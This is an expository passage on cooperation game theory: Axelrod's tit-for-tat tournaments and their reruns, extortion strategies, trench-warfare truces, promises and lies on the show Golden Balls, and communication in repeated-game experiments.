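Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four traits. It was nice, meaning that it never defected first. It was retaliatory, so nobody gained by continuing to defect against it. It was forgiving, because it returned to cooperation as soon as the other player did. And it was clear, so others could work out that cooperating with it was their best course.

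To check that the result did not depend on one set of entrants, Axelrod recalculated the scores as if different types of program had been more common. Tit-for-tat won five of the six versions and came second in the other. He also simulated a series of future tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. HARRINGTON, the one program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak programs. As these disappeared, it lost its source of points, and it was extinct by the thousandth generation. Tit-for-tat was then the most common program and still growing fastest.

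### Why tit-for-tat never wins a match

Tit-for-tat came first overall without outscoring a single opponent. The following short match shows why. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent's move** | C | D | D | C | C | D | |
| **Tit-for-tat's move** | C | C | D | D | C | C | |
| **Opponent's points** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
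| **Tit-for-tat's points** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

After five rounds the score is 12 each. The opponent then defects in the last round, when tit-for-tat can't retaliate, and finishes five points ahead.

The same thing happens in a match of any length. Tit-for-tat defects only in the round after its opponent defects, so the opponent defects either as often as tit-for-tat or once more. With these payoffs, a player who defects alone gains five points on the other, and no other outcome changes the gap between them. Tit-for-tat therefore draws if the opponent cooperates in the last round and loses by five points if the opponent defects.

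Tit-for-tat won the tournaments through mutual cooperation, which gave both it and its opponents good scores. Programs that tried to beat their opponents often fell into long stretches of mutual defection, in which each side earned about 1 point a round.

### One mistake and its echo

Tit-for-tat has the same problem against a program that defects only occasionally. Hofstadter describes JOSS, a first-tournament entry that played tit-for-tat but had a 10 per cent chance of defecting after the other player cooperated. Its match with tit-for-tat ended 230 to 225, barely more than each would have scored if both had defected throughout.

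As in the Harvard games with random errors, a single mistake can lead two tit-for-tat players to take turns defecting. The table shows how much this lowers their payoffs when A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| **B's move** | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **A's points** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
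| **B's points** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

From round 2 onwards, each player averages 2.5 points instead of 3, and only another mistake can break the pattern. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until the next mistake. When mistakes are rare and equally likely in either direction, the two players spend a quarter of a very long match both cooperating, a quarter both defecting, and half taking turns to defect. They average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose by tossing coins. If mistakes are rarer, the players take longer to reach the same average.

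Generous tit-for-tat, which the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. If each player ignores a defection one time in three, the alternation above lasts three rounds on average, counting the one with the mistake. A constant defector exploits this, but averages only about 2.3 points a round, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

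Nowak and Sigmund also promoted win-stay lose-shift. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) defines it as cooperating in the first round and after any round in which both players made the same move, and defecting otherwise. If both players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. The strategy does poorly against a constant defector because it cooperates every other round. It earns an average of half a point per round, while tit-for-tat would earn about 1.

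### Extortion strategies

In 2012, William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found strategies that seemed to overturn Axelrod's advice. They showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy uses this relationship to give its player most of the gains from cooperation. With the strategy below, the extortioner's average exceeds 1 point, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as the opponent's does.

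| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 3.73 points and the opponent 1.91, which are 2.73 and 0.91 more than the 1 point each would get from mutual defection. The opponent could refuse to be exploited by always defecting, but would then average only 1 point. An opponent who looks only for the highest score will therefore end up cooperating every time.

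Tit-for-tat does not give in to extortion. It never falls more than five points behind, so in a long match the two players' average scores are practically equal. But an extortioner keeps its gain over mutual defection three times as large as its opponent's. Both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero, so an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player end up defecting against each other. Two extortioners do the same.

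The main reply to Press and Dyson rests on this last result. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze argued in 2013 that extortion cannot last in an evolving population, because extortioners meet each other more often as they become common. HARRINGTON failed for a related reason. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had already tried extortioners and their relatives in a small tournament. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) added all the Stewart and Plotkin strategies to Axelrod's field. A generous relative of the extortion strategies came first. A player using it accepts a larger share than the opponent of any loss from failing to cooperate. Tit-for-tat came fourth. Extortion works best against an opponent who adapts and has nobody else to play with.

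### Rerunning the tournaments

Knight and colleagues also tested how much the result of Axelrod's second tournament depended on luck. The code for the entries survives, though the program that ran the tournament does not. They got the old code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31 per cent. The original runner-up usually finished around twelfth, perhaps because of a bug that Knight and colleagues found and fixed.

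They then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received more entries, drawing on 209 strategies that others had written since. Tit-for-tat would still have won in 85 per cent of cases with one of these added, and in 61 per cent with three. But most of the entries were still the original ones, which suited tit-for-tat unusually well. Programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds, and many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

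In a tournament of all 272 strategies, Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the highest of any original entry. Researchers had used machine learning to train eleven of the top sixteen. Borufsen's program also beat tit-for-tat in the original field when one move in a hundred went wrong. It resembles tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating defections, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile. The test with errors is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written different programs if Axelrod had warned them about errors.

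*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises a related study of 195 strategies, in which winners tended to be adaptable, clever and slightly envious. This contradicts Axelrod's advice to avoid envy and keep strategies simple, but not his advice to be nice and to reciprocate.

Rapoport and colleagues changed the format of Axelrod's first tournament. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 per cent of these tournaments, while two other programs won 30 and 25 per cent.

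The scores suggest that this was because both programs cooperated for 198 rounds and defected in the last two. Each earned 600 points against tit-for-tat, which earned 595, and they earned 596 each against one another, as programs that play this way would. Defecting twice against tit-for-tat earns 5 points and then 1, the same total as cooperating twice, but it lowers tit-for-tat's score by five points, which can decide a close tournament. This strategy depends on knowing which round is the last, which was impossible in Axelrod's second tournament.

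Rapoport and colleagues also point out that tit-for-tat would have come last if Axelrod had counted matches won. But counting wins changes the aim of the game. A suspect who wants a short sentence has no reason to prefer four years in prison to two just because the accomplice would then get five.

### The team that won in 2004

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, researchers held another tournament, with 223 programs and occasional random errors. The rules let each competitor enter several programs. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 and took the top three places.

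The Southampton programs opened each match with a prearranged sequence of moves. If both programs played the right sequence, they treated each other as teammates. The one chosen to score highly then kept defecting while its partner kept cooperating, so the first earned 5 points a round and the second earned none. The sacrificed programs also defected against outsiders to lower rivals' scores, and many of them finished near the bottom.

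This arrangement earned two teammates only 5 points a round between them, while cooperating would have earned them 6. It worked because the organisers ranked individual programs, and the team cared only about its best ones. The team was aiming for the one-sided outcome that Armstrong had wanted to prevent.

The agreement was out-of-band communication, since the team made it before play began. During the matches, the programs could exchange nothing but moves, so the team used the moves as a code. A ban on messages would not have prevented this. Some of the moves in the greeting gave up points, and an error could garble it, so the team used ideas from coding theory to make it more reliable.

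The result is little help to a lone player choosing a strategy, but it shows that a tournament can stop measuring individual strategies once some players work for the same side.

### Truces between the trenches

Soldiers on the Western Front also had to communicate through their actions once their commanders had forbidden them to talk. Axelrod came across the case by chance in a sociology journal's review of *Trench Warfare 1914–18*, by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth. Ashworth used diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. According to Pan Macmillan's summary of the book, soldiers spent 90 per cent of their time in combat outside the great battles. During that time they had more choice about how hard to fight.

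Enemy units often faced each other for long periods across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Axelrod treats each battalion of about a thousand men as a player. A battalion could either shoot to kill or avoid killing by holding its fire or aiming to miss.

Some of the earliest truces probably began at mealtimes. In November 1914, both sides fetched rations after dark, and the front became quiet at that hour. Elsewhere, bad weather stopped the fighting, which sometimes did not fully resume when the weather improved. By Christmas many soldiers were meeting their enemies, and over the following months some arranged truces by shouting or signalling. Commanders responded with courts martial and punished whole battalions, so open agreements became rare.

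After that, soldiers showed their intentions mainly by how they fired. German snipers would shoot at one spot on a cottage wall until they had made a hole in it, to show that they could have hit a man. A British gun fired at the same target at seven every evening, so punctually that some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. This kind of shooting looked aggressive to headquarters, but the enemy could see that it was harmless.

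Soldiers often answered a breach of the truce with two or three shots for each one fired at them. A British officer wrote that his men held back their rifle grenades unless the Germans became noisy, because the Germans returned three for each. This is harsher than tit-for-tat, but it follows the same logic and deters more. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, three rounds of punishment deter a single defection if δ is at least about 0.42, while tit-for-tat's one round requires a δ of at least two thirds, provided the offender accepts the punishment without firing back. Harsh retaliation could also have set off a growing feud. Axelrod suggests that feuds tended to die down because many of the shots missed.

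Artillery caused more difficulty because gunners were further back and had less to fear from retaliation. Infantrymen gave presents to the artillery's forward observers and asked them not to start trouble. Northcott and Alexandrova describe a less direct method that Ashworth found. When enemy guns shelled the infantry, the infantry had its own gunners shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed their side's gunners to stop.

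Battalions changed places with their reserves about every eight days, and the departing men explained the local arrangements to the new ones. In one sector, after a salvo broke the peace, a German soldier climbed up and called across, "We are very sorry about that; we hope no one was hurt", and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod reads this as real regret, and concludes that long cooperation had made the soldiers value each other's safety. If so, the truces depended on the payoffs and also changed them.

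### How ordered raids ended the truces

Senior officers wanted constant aggression, but they couldn't easily tell whether a man was aiming to kill. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land.

Raids were much harder to fake. Commanders ordered between ten and two hundred men to attack an enemy trench and kill or capture the soldiers in it. Headquarters could check that a raid had taken place, because it produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. The other side retaliated at a time nobody could predict, and men who had lost friends wanted revenge. According to Axelrod, the British command began raiding partly to show its French allies that it was doing its share, and did not realise that the policy would destroy the truces.

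The soldiers understood the problem. Ashworth quotes a soldier's story in which British troops, under orders to raid, visit the Germans to ask for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse but offer the body of a comrade who has just died, if the British will bury him decently. Headquarters gets its proof and nobody has to fight. The story is fiction, and real units had no such way to satisfy their commanders.

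Northcott and Alexandrova note that Ashworth blames the breakdown of the truces not only on raids but also on tunnelling under enemy trenches and friction between front-line troops and the rest of the army. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and most of the front had no truce even before raiding increased.

### Did soldiers gain by shooting?

The trench fighting was a prisoner's dilemma only if a battalion did better by shooting whether or not the enemy shot. Axelrod argues that it did, because each enemy soldier killed was one fewer to face if headquarters later ordered a major battle. Restraint was possible because the two sides faced each other repeatedly, so each could retaliate if the other attacked.

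The statistician Andrew Gelman rejected this account in *Methodology as ideology* (2008). He summarises the objection on the website Good Authority, writing that it was safer for soldiers not to shoot and that their commanders had to manipulate the situation to make them shoot. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in 1986. Gelman claims no special knowledge of the war and, like Axelrod, relies on Ashworth.

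The disagreement is about whether T is greater than R. Suppose that shooting at a quiet enemy makes a battalion safer in some future battle by an amount *g* but exposes it to an immediate risk *k*. Then T − R = *g* − *k*. If *g* is larger, each side is tempted to break the truce, and only the prospect of retaliation stops it. If *k* is larger, a battalion facing a quiet enemy does best to stay quiet even if the two will never meet again. It may still want to shoot back at an enemy who shoots, so each side needs reassurance that the other will stay quiet, but they don't need to expect to meet again.

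Several points favour Gelman. Axelrod supports his ordering with a short argument about future battles and does not estimate *g*. A single battalion might have killed a few men in a week of sniping, but the enemy could replace them and might never attack in that sector. Soldiers also went to some trouble to avoid fighting, as the coil of wire shows.

Retaliation fits both Axelrod's account and the view that soldiers had nothing to gain by firing. Although nobody needs to deter an enemy who has no wish to shoot, soldiers on both sides had orders to shoot. The threat of three German grenades for each British one gave British soldiers a reason to hold back despite their orders, whether or not they would have gained anything by firing. Displays of marksmanship fit both accounts for the same reason.

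Some of the dispute also depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is a single shot, the enemy's reply comes in a later round, so the first shot may well look tempting on its own. If a round is a whole day, the reply counts toward that day's payoff, and shooting may never have been worthwhile. Ashworth's evidence shows that soldiers expected a reply, but it can't settle which description is right.

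A better test is how battalions behaved when they were about to leave the trenches. On Axelrod's account, a departing battalion had a motive to do some damage first, like a player in a known last round, but on Gelman's it had none. Departing units usually passed the truce on to their replacements, as Gelman would expect. But they normally came back after a rest, and they may have cared about the men who took over, so the test is not decisive.

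The pattern of truces is hard to explain by repetition alone. Ashworth found them overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units mostly kept fighting. Both kinds of unit faced the same enemy for long periods, so both could have based a truce on retaliation, but they differed in their attitudes and incentives. Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that Ashworth's history explains the truces and that the prisoner's dilemma adds nothing to it. This goes a little too far, since retaliation clearly helped hold the truces together. But neither retaliation nor long contact shows that soldiers were tempted to shoot, and without that temptation they were not in a prisoner's dilemma.

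## Promises before a single decision: the television game Golden Balls

On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two strangers talked briefly about a jackpot, and then each secretly chose to share it or take it. They chose once, and nothing bound them to what they had said. The temptation was a known sum of money, whereas it is hard to know whether soldiers on the Western Front were tempted to break their truces. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler analysed 287 of the 288 episodes that ITV broadcast between June 2007 and December 2009.

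Each episode began with four contestants who had never met. They received balls containing sums of £10 to £75,000 or the word "killer", and they could lie about the ones only they could see. They voted out two of the four over two rounds. A random draw of five balls then set the jackpot. Each cash ball added its value, and each killer ball divided the running total by ten. The two finalists talked, then each picked a ball marked "split" or "steal". A's share of the jackpot comes first in each cell.

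| | B splits | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A splits** | half, half | nothing, all |
| **A steals** | all, nothing | nothing, nothing |

If the jackpot counts as 1, then T is 1, R is ½, and P and S are both 0, because a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing whether they split or steal. A prisoner's dilemma requires P to be greater than S, so this game just misses the definition. The Big Questions' *Best Negotiator Ever* (2012) points out that paying each contestant £1 when both steal would make it a true dilemma. Game theorists call stealing weakly dominant here because it is never worse than splitting and sometimes better.

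Because of this small difference, the outcomes where one player steals and the other splits are equilibria, along with mutual theft, since the victim can't gain by switching to steal. Mutual splitting is not an equilibrium, because either player could double their money by stealing.

It also means that the cost of splitting depends on the opponent. If the opponent splits with probability q, a contestant earns q/2 of the jackpot on average by splitting and q by stealing. Splitting therefore costs half the jackpot for a contestant who is certain the opponent will split, but nothing for one who is certain the opponent will steal and wants to look generous on television. A promise to split is cheap talk, like the suspects' promises to stay silent.

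### How often contestants split

Of the 574 finalists, 52.8 per cent split. Both finalists split in 31 per cent of episodes, only one did in 44 per cent, and both stole in 25 per cent. If finalists had been paired at random, both would have split in 28 per cent of episodes and both would have stolen in 22 per cent, so their choices were only slightly more alike than expected by chance. Both finalists in an episode faced the same jackpot, which could explain some of the similarity.

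The jackpot averaged £13,416, with a median of £4,300. About a fifth of the finalists were playing for more than a typical British worker earned in a year. At the median jackpot, a player whose opponent had a 53 per cent chance of splitting gave up about £1,140 on average by splitting instead of stealing.

Contestants on similar shows also gave up money. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2006) found in *A Public Dilemma* that 40 per cent of contestants on a Dutch programme cooperated. On the American show *Friend or Foe*, almost half did. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) found that behaviour there stayed the same as the stakes rose from $200 to more than $10,000.

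On *Golden Balls*, 73 per cent of finalists split when the jackpot was £500 or less. The rate fell to about 45 per cent for larger sums and was roughly flat above £1,500. A few hundred pounds would be a large stake in most laboratory games, but contestants who had hoped for tens of thousands seem to have thought it too little to steal. Van den Assem and colleagues call this "big peanuts". In the early episodes, contestants were more likely to split a given jackpot if a luckier draw could have made it much bigger. The effect faded in later episodes, when contestants had been able to watch the show and learn what a normal jackpot was.

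At age 20, men were about 22 percentage points less likely to split than women. Men became more cooperative with age, and from 46 onwards they split more often than women. The 28 finalists whose opponent had earlier tried to vote them off were about 21 percentage points less likely to split. Forty-one per cent of finalists had lied about the balls in the first round, but lying had no detectable effect on how the other finalist responded. Contestants may have regarded these lies as bluffing, which is part of the game.

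The setting makes it hard to tell why people split. Producers chose the contestants partly for their characters, and millions of viewers might think a thief greedy or a victim foolish. Some contestants may have split because they expected their opponent to steal and wanted to look good while losing.

### Explicit promises and vaguer ones

Before choosing, 53 per cent of finalists explicitly promised to split. They were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than comparable finalists who had not promised, which made a promise the best single predictor of splitting. Van den Assem and colleagues did not count remarks such as "you can trust me" or "I want us to split", because the speaker had not said what they would do.

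In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) looked more closely at this distinction, sorting statements by whether the speaker expressed the intention outright and whether the speaker attached a condition. The examples below illustrate the four types.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "I will split." | "I will split if you do." |
| **Implicit** | "You can trust me." | "You can trust me if I can trust you." |

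They suggested that people who plan to steal would rather not tell an outright lie, so they choose words they can later defend as true. A contestant who says "I will split if you do" and then steals can claim to have expected the other player to steal, but that excuse doesn't work after a plain "I will split". As they expected, contestants who hedged with a condition or a hint were less likely to split.

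In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) report that Turmunkh and colleagues used 284 episodes, in which 48 per cent of finalists stole, although more than 83 per cent of conversations included a statement about intending to split. In their own sample of 430 finalists from 215 episodes, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that finalists who made explicit, unconditional promises were 43 per cent less likely to steal, and those who used more positive language than the median were 33 per cent more likely to steal.

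Few contestants seem to have used this information. Finalists whose opponents had promised to split were, if anything, about 8 percentage points less likely to split themselves, although this result was borderline significant. Belot and colleagues likewise found that Dutch contestants' choices were unrelated to their opponents' promises.

Contestants may have been unable to tell which promises were reliable. Van den Assem and colleagues lean towards this explanation because contestants did respond to votes against them, and so were willing to treat opponents differently. Alternatively, a believable promise may make a decent person want to split in return, but it also raises what someone inclined to steal expects to gain. These opposite responses could offset each other and leave the average almost unchanged, even if everyone had understood the promise.

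People who already intended to split may have been more willing to say so, so the 31-point difference doesn't show that promising made anyone split. On the Dutch show, the host sometimes asked contestants for a promise. Van den Assem and colleagues summarise a later paper in which Belot and her colleagues found that voluntary promises predicted cooperation, but promises made at the host's request did not. A contestant who planned to steal could avoid the subject if nobody raised it, but had to lie or reveal the plan if asked directly. Voluntary promises are therefore probably informative partly because some contestants who plan to steal choose not to make them.

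### The contestant who promised to steal

In one episode with a jackpot of £13,600, a finalist called Nick told his opponent, Ibrahim, that he was going to steal. Nick promised to give Ibrahim half the money after the show if Ibrahim split. The table shows what Ibrahim could expect.

| | Nick steals and shares later | Nick steals and keeps it all | Nick splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ibrahim splits** | £6,800 | £0 | £6,800 |
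| **Ibrahim steals** | £0 | £0 | £13,600 |

If Nick had promised to split and Ibrahim had believed him, Ibrahim could have gained an extra £6,800 by stealing instead of splitting. Nick's threat to steal removed that opportunity. If Nick was certain to steal, Ibrahim would get nothing by stealing too, so even a slim chance that Nick would share the money afterwards was a reason to split.

Let t be the probability, in Ibrahim's mind, that Nick will steal, and let s be the probability that Nick will share the money if he does. Splitting earns Ibrahim more on average when

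**t × s > 1 − t.**

If Ibrahim is 90 per cent sure that Nick will steal, an 11 per cent chance that Nick will share the money afterwards is enough to make splitting worthwhile. If he is only 60 per cent sure, he needs a 67 per cent chance. If he thinks Nick is more likely to split than to steal, stealing is his better choice even if he fully trusts the promise to share. Nick's plan therefore depended on making his threat to steal more convincing than his promise to share.

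Ibrahim also did not want to be made a fool of. *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"* (Brams and Mor, 2019) cites a Radiolab radio interview in which he was asked whether he would have split if he had known that Nick would. He answered, "No, never." He would rather both of them left with nothing than be tricked into splitting with a thief, so he needed to trust Nick more before he would split. If he was certain that Nick would steal, and would have given up £3,400 to avoid being tricked, he needed at least a one in three chance that Nick would share the money to make splitting worthwhile.

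Ibrahim and Nick both split, and each went home with £6,800. Priceonomics' *How do you convince someone you’re honest?* notes that nothing guaranteed that Nick would keep his word outside the game. Under the rules, a player who stole alone owned the whole jackpot. The host could have forbidden private deals but did not object to this one. Only his conscience and the audience's opinion gave Nick a reason to keep his promise, and because he split, nobody found out whether he would have paid.

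Brams and Mor explain Nick's choice by assuming that he wanted viewers to see him act honourably. In their model, his worst outcome is keeping the money after promising to share it, and his best is splitting at once, because the audience can see it. They acknowledge that they worked backwards from the players' choices to their motives. The explanation is plausible, but the main evidence that Nick valued his honour is that he split. Ibrahim's interview is better evidence of motive, although he gave it after the event.

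A later contestant would find the trick harder to use. An opponent who had seen this episode would have reason to think that someone who loudly announces that they will steal is really going to split. That would lower t, and once t is below one half, the opponent does better by stealing.

### Talk in controlled experiments

Every pair of finalists on *Golden Balls* could talk, so experiments that let only some pairs talk give a better measure of its effect. In 1995, David Sally combined 37 experiments published between 1958 and 1992 and found that communication raised cooperation by roughly 40 per cent, according to *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010). Communication was one of the few features of the experiments that had a significant effect.

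*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites later reviews by Balliet (2010) and by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2025) as evidence that communication is among the strongest aids to cooperation in social dilemmas. The averages in these reviews are a rough guide to *Golden Balls*, which has a single decision, because the reviews by Sally and Balliet include games of several rounds, in which talk can help for other reasons.

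How people communicate makes a large difference to how much they cooperate. Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, report that Sally found more cooperation when people could speak or when the experimenter asked them for promises, but not when they could only write. In another study they describe, people gave more to a shared fund when they could use a chat room than when they could exchange only numbers, and still more when they met face to face.

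Sally's result on requested promises and the result from the Dutch show can both hold, because they come from different comparisons. Sally compared experiments in which people had to promise with experiments in which they did not. Asking everyone for a promise could make the whole group more cooperative without helping an observer tell who is lying.

Bracht and Feltovich tested limited messages in a trust game. An investor can end the game, which gives the investor 2 points and the other player, the allocator, nothing. If the investor invests, the allocator can split the proceeds, for 4 points each, or keep all 8. Some allocators could first send a message, but only "Keep" or "Split". The message had little effect on either player. "Split" is explicit, so explicit wording alone isn't enough to make a promise work. Receivers may need to hear the promise in the sender's own words, or senders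 may need to have chosen the words themselves.

### Why people keep their word

One explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing someone. On this view, a promise matters because it raises the listener's hopes, and the speaker feels worse about letting down a person who expected more. In the trust game, suppose the allocator thinks the investor expects a split with probability b, and so expects 4b points. If the allocator loses g points to guilt for every point of disappointment, keeping the money is worth 8 − 4gb and splitting it is worth 4, so splitting is better when gb is greater than 1.

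If g is 1.5, the allocator keeps the money when b is 50 per cent and splits it when b is 80 per cent. A promise that raises the investor's expectations by that much changes the allocator's decision, although the payoffs in points stay the same.

In 2006, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg found support for this explanation in experiments with a kind of trust game. Players who sent promises tended to behave more cooperatively, and players were more likely to cooperate the more they thought the other player expected it. Guilt would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if people who have already decided to cooperate assume that others expect it of them.

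A simpler explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the listener expects. If the allocator's discomfort at breaking a promise outweighs 4 points, the allocator splits even if the investor never believed the promise.

Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, separated these two explanations. In their trust game, the second player wrote a message in their own words, but half the time the experimenters replaced it with an empty sheet, which couldn't raise the first player's hopes. Even when the message never arrived, people who had written a promise were more trustworthy than those who had not. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that a promise commits the person who makes it, apart from any effect on the person who receives it.

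The result is hard to explain by guilt alone, but, like the *Golden Balls* figures, it leaves open whether promising itself changes how people behave. Although chance determined which messages arrived, the players chose whether to promise. Trustworthy people may have written more promises, and they might have behaved just as well if they had been unable to write messages.

The vague language on *Golden Balls* gives some further support to the idea that people dislike breaking their word. Someone who says "you can trust me" and then steals disappoints the opponent about as much as an outright liar does. If guilt over that disappointment were the only concern, a thief would gain little by choosing the vaguer phrase. Choosing words they can defend later makes more sense if people also mind saying something false.

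Talk could instead increase cooperation by making strangers feel that they belong to the same group, in which case it should help even when nobody promises anything. But the psychologists Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland, in 1994 work cited by Anwar and Georgalos, attributed the benefit of group discussion largely to the commitments people made and then honoured. On *Golden Balls*, van den Assem and colleagues found no tendency to cooperate with people of a similar background. This is weak evidence against group feeling, because two finalists who have survived the same show may feel some kinship whatever their age or education.

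### How well people would have to read each other

People might also cooperate after talking because they can tell what the other person will do. Bachi and colleagues describe experiments by the economist Robert Frank in which people talked for 30 minutes before playing a prisoner's dilemma. They predicted their partners' choices quite accurately, and about 84 per cent made the same choice they expected from their partner. When people had only 10 minutes to talk, they predicted less accurately and cooperated less.

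Bachi and colleagues modeled this idea. Before talking, each player chooses a rule for how to act. During the conversation, each player has a probability p of discovering the other's rule and otherwise learns nothing. Suppose both players follow this rule: defect if you discover that the other player has a different rule, and cooperate otherwise.

Two players with this rule always cooperate, and each earns R. A player who plans to defect earns P if the other finds out and T if not. The rule is therefore an equilibrium when R ≥ pP + (1 − p)T, which rearranges to

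**p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

This is the grim-trigger condition with p in place of δ, because a defector here risks being detected before the only round rather than facing retaliation in later rounds. The threshold is 0.5 both for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and for *Golden Balls*.

Discovering the other player's plan in half of conversations is demanding, but contestants did not always split, and partial cooperation requires less. Suppose players sometimes steal when they can't tell what the other player plans, so that each splits with an overall probability of x. A player who follows this rule earns x − x²/2 of the jackpot on average, and a player who always steals earns x − p, where p is the probability that a player discovers the other's plan. The rule is an equilibrium if p is at least x²/2. The finalists split 53 per cent of the time, which would require each player to discover the other's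 plan in only about 14 per cent of conversations.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested how well people could predict what finalists would do. They showed 615 people 20 clips each of the final conversations and asked how likely the speaker was to steal. Viewers who received no feedback judged correctly 54.1 per cent of the time. Since 54 per cent of the finalists in the full sample split, someone who guessed "split" every time would do about as well. Telling viewers the right answer after each clip did not improve their accuracy. A computer program that used facial expressions, voice, wording and other details was right 65.6 per cent of the time about finalists who were not in its training data.

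These viewers made mistakes, whereas players in the model by Bachi and colleagues either learn the truth or learn nothing. To see how mistakes matter, suppose that contestants always judge their opponent, are equally accurate about honest people and thieves, and split unless the opponent looks like a thief. The table compares what a contestant would earn against someone who follows this rule.

| How often judgements are right | Average share of the jackpot for following the rule | Average share for always stealing |
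|---|---|---|
| 54% | 39% | 46% |
| 59% | 42% | 41% |
| 66% | 44% | 34% |

At 54 per cent accuracy, close to the viewers' level, the rule earns less than stealing. It starts to earn more at about 59 per cent, a modest level though higher than the viewers reached, and it earns comfortably more at the program's accuracy. The finalists may have been better judges than the viewers, because they had spent a whole show together while the viewers were strangers watching a clip. But the finalists' last conversation lasted only about 20 seconds on average, and they did not act on explicit promises, the best clue available.

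Even if A can read B perfectly, A would earn more by stealing after discovering that B is going to split. Bachi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that players cannot change their rules after choosing them. Frank argues that emotions commit people to act against their immediate interest, and that others can see those emotions because they are hard to fake. On his account, a player must be honest as well as able to recognise honesty in others.

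## Conversation during a repeated game

Colleagues and business partners can keep talking throughout their dealings, unlike finalists on *Golden Balls*, who talked and chose only once. In a repeated game, conversation can help players settle on one of the many equilibria, which it can't do in a one-shot dilemma. Players can also talk after one of them has defected. This may save the relationship, but a player who expects to be forgiven has less reason to cooperate.

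### Choosing an equilibrium

Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, ran an experiment on such conversations with 458 participants at the University of Konstanz. Each participant played seven games, each with a new partner, and after every round the game had a 0.8 probability of continuing. The players are like two workers who make things for each other. Each chooses whether to make an effort, but one time in ten, careful work turns out badly or careless work turns out well. Each player's points depend on their own choice and the result their partner delivers. The table shows a player's average points per round, allowing for these errors.

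| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 27 | 3 |
| **Player defects** | 35 | 19 |

Suppose that players can see each other's real choices, and that each player either follows grim trigger or always defects. A player can then expect these totals over a whole game.

| | Partner follows grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player follows grim trigger** | 135 | 79 |
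| **Player always defects** | 111 | 95 |

Each player does best by matching the partner, so a promise to cooperate as long as the partner does is worth keeping if the partner believes it and acts on it. Without conversation, cooperating is the better choice only for a player who is at least 40 per cent sure that the partner will follow grim trigger. In the last three games, only 38 per cent of the players who could not talk opened by cooperating, so someone who had learned how others behaved had a slight reason to defect.

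Dvorak and Fehrler let some pairs chat by computer for two minutes before the first round. Other pairs could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round, and a third group could not chat. They also varied what players could observe. Some players saw their partner's real choice as well as the result. Under public monitoring, players saw only how both players' choices had turned out. Under private monitoring, they saw only their own result, so they could not tell how their choice had looked to their partner. The table shows how many players cooperated in the first round of the last three games.

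| What players could see | No chat | One chat | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real choices and results** | 38% | 98% | 100% |
| **Both results** | 28% | 92% | 97% |
| **Only the result they received** | 43% | 96% | 98% |

After a single chat, players began almost every game by cooperating. Over all rounds of all seven games, the chat raised cooperation by 53 percentage points when players could see each other's actual choices, 39 under public monitoring and 44 under private monitoring. By the last three games, the estimated share of players who always defected was at most 2 per cent in every version with chat, compared with 42 to 62 per cent without it. Players needed some practice before chat worked this well. In their first three games, 25 to 37 per cent of those with a single chat still always defected.

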